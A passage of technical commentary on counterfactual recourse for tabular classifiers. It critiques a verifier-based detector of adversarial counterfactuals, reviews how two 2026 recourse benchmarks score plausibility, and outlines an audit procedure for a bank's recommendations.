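In *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024) try to exploit knowledge of the original input, which ordinary attack detectors lack. They train a second classifier, the verifier, to estimate the probability that two rows belong to the same class. They form every possible pair of customers in the training data and label each pair "same" or "different" from the recorded outcomes.

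The original model implies a probability for the same question. Suppose it gives the rejected application a 20% chance of being a good risk and the changed application 90%. The probability that both have the same label is then:

0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.26

If the verifier's estimate is 0.30, the two estimates differ by 0.04 and the recommendation passes. If the verifier's estimate is 0.75, it rates the two applications as probably the same class, although the model classifies the first as a bad risk and the second as a good one. The difference of 0.49 suggests that the changed application is an adversarial example. Friedbaum and colleagues compute this difference for pairs of real test cases from different classes and set the cut-off at the value that 10% of those pairs exceed. They accept that the check will reject about a tenth of good changes.

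They tested the check on four tables, with neural networks as the models. Each person had a goal, such as a predicted chance of at least 85% of passing the bar exam. The table shows the share of people whom each method brought close enough to the goal at the largest budget, before and after verification:

| Method | Adult | Law school | Diabetes | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedbaum and colleagues' search | 81% → 67% | 100% → 100% | 98% → 62% | 100% → 85% |
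| Wachter and colleagues | 78% → 45% | 99% → 95% | 64% → 35% | 81% → 58% |
| DiCE | 78% → 59% | 100% → 98% | 71% → 47% | 77% → 58% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% → 0% | 99% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 31% → 0% |

Friedbaum and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. The table's threshold for "close enough" is generous, allowing a divergence of up to 0.5. With natural logarithms, a predicted chance of about 41% of passing the bar exam would count as close to the goal of 85%. Some of the successes may therefore be people the model still predicts will fail.

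Friedbaum and colleagues conclude from the last row that the verifier eliminates inputs that fool the classifier, but the comparison favours the verifier. They restricted the recourse methods to permitted changes and, for their own search, rounded the results to valid values. They let the Carlini–Wagner attack change any feature and return impossible values, such as a fraction of a category. The verifier may have rejected the attack's outputs because of these values, not because they fool the classifier. Running the attack under the same restrictions as the recourse methods would show whether it did.

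The paper's main experiments also report no true labels for the changed rows, so nobody knows how many of the rejected recommendations were adversarial. On the diabetes table, the check removed more than a third of the successes from the paper's own search, far more than the planned tenth. Many of those may have been adversarial, or the cut-off may not suit counterfactuals. It comes from pairs of different people, who usually differ in many features, whereas a counterfactual is nearly identical to its original. The verifier has seen few nearly identical pairs with different labels, so it may be too quick to call such pairs "same".

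A result on German Credit shows the opposite error. At a cost of zero, their search brought 73% of people close to the goal by advising them to close empty accounts. After verification, 58% remained, so the verifier passed about four fifths of this advice. Like getting a pet in the earlier example, closing an empty account hardly changes anyone's ability to repay. But people without such accounts may well have repaid more often in the bank's records, and the verifier learned from the same records as the model.

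Friedbaum and colleagues argue that an attack on the model should not work on the verifier, because the two have different tasks. They also prove a bound on how much worse the verifier can do on new pairs than on its training pairs. Leaving out constants, the bound for n rows, k classes and d features is:

(k / √(n² − k²n))^(1/d)

For 1,000 customers, two classes and 20 features, this comes to 0.73. Halving it would take about a million times as many customers. The theorem also covers only pairs drawn from the same population as the training data, and a search doesn't draw its results from that population.

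### What the benchmarks score

Neither of the two large benchmarks published in 2026 checks the true label of a changed row. RecourseBench (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports five measures, none of which needs true labels. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), published in July, covers 14 methods and 18 datasets. It reports much the same measures but uses a density estimate instead of closeness to the training data.

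Measures of plausibility don't separate the two kinds of output, even indirectly. RecourseBench averages the distance to the nearest training rows regardless of their labels, so a changed application surrounded by defaulters scores well. CEL estimates density within the desired class but defines that class by the model's own predictions. In the loan example, 24% of the pet owners whom the model accepts are bad risks, and a density model trained on those predictions would treat these bad risks as typical members of the creditworthy class. CEL could avoid this by fitting the density to recorded outcomes.

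RecourseBench comes nearest to an outside check with a measure it calls future validity. Ahmed and colleagues generate recourse for a model trained on German Credit, then test it on a second model trained on South German Credit. For neural networks, both models accepted between 34% and 100% of the recourse, depending on which of seven methods generated it. South German Credit is a corrected version of the same 1970s data, although the paper presents it as a later, shifted population. The result is therefore more informative about errors from wrongly coded columns than about new customers.

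The amount of expert work required partly explains the omission. RecourseBench covers roughly 200 combinations of method, model and dataset, with up to 50 people in each, so experts would have to judge as many as 10,000 rows. Artificial data would require no reviewers. CEL already includes datasets such as Moons and Blobs, whose generating rules determine how likely each label is at any point. Adding a score for agreement with those rules would at least show which methods produce adversarial results when the true label probabilities are known.

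### The order of an audit

An auditor should settle how the bank produces its recommendations before looking at any of them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines whether auditors with full, partial or no access to a provider's procedure can detect that it shows only the explanations that suit it. Even with full access they can detect very little, because many valid counterfactuals exist and flexible settings can hide a deliberate choice. The paper recommends reproducible, standardised procedures rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. In practice, the auditor would have the bank commit to its model, search method, settings and random seeds, then draw the sample of rejected applicants and run the search independently.

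Next, the auditor rounds the values in each row to valid ones, corrects the totals and runs the model again. They separately count rows that describe an impossible person.

The next check is to inspect the changed features, because this takes little effort and catches errors that every model may share. If the advice changes only irrelevant features, either the advice is adversarial or the original rejection was wrong and the applicant needs a review.

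The auditor can then use the automatic checks to flag any remaining rows that are far from real cases, unconnected to any correctly classified case, or classified differently by other models. The other models should include one trained on separate customers if the bank has enough data. A flag is a reason for a closer look, but adversarial advice can pass all of these checks, so the reviewers must also see some unflagged rows.

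Suppose 1,000 recommendations remain and the checks flag 200. Reviewers who haven't seen the model's scores judge 50 random rows from each group and approve 20 of the flagged rows and 40 of the others. The estimated approval rate is 0.2 · 40% + 0.8 · 80% = 72%, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 81%. The unweighted rate of 60 out of 100 is too low because flagged rows make up half the sample but only a fifth of the recommendations. The bank could withhold the flagged recommendations until someone has reviewed each of them. But the reviewers also rejected a fifth of the unflagged rows, so about 160 of the remaining 800 applicants would still get bad advice.
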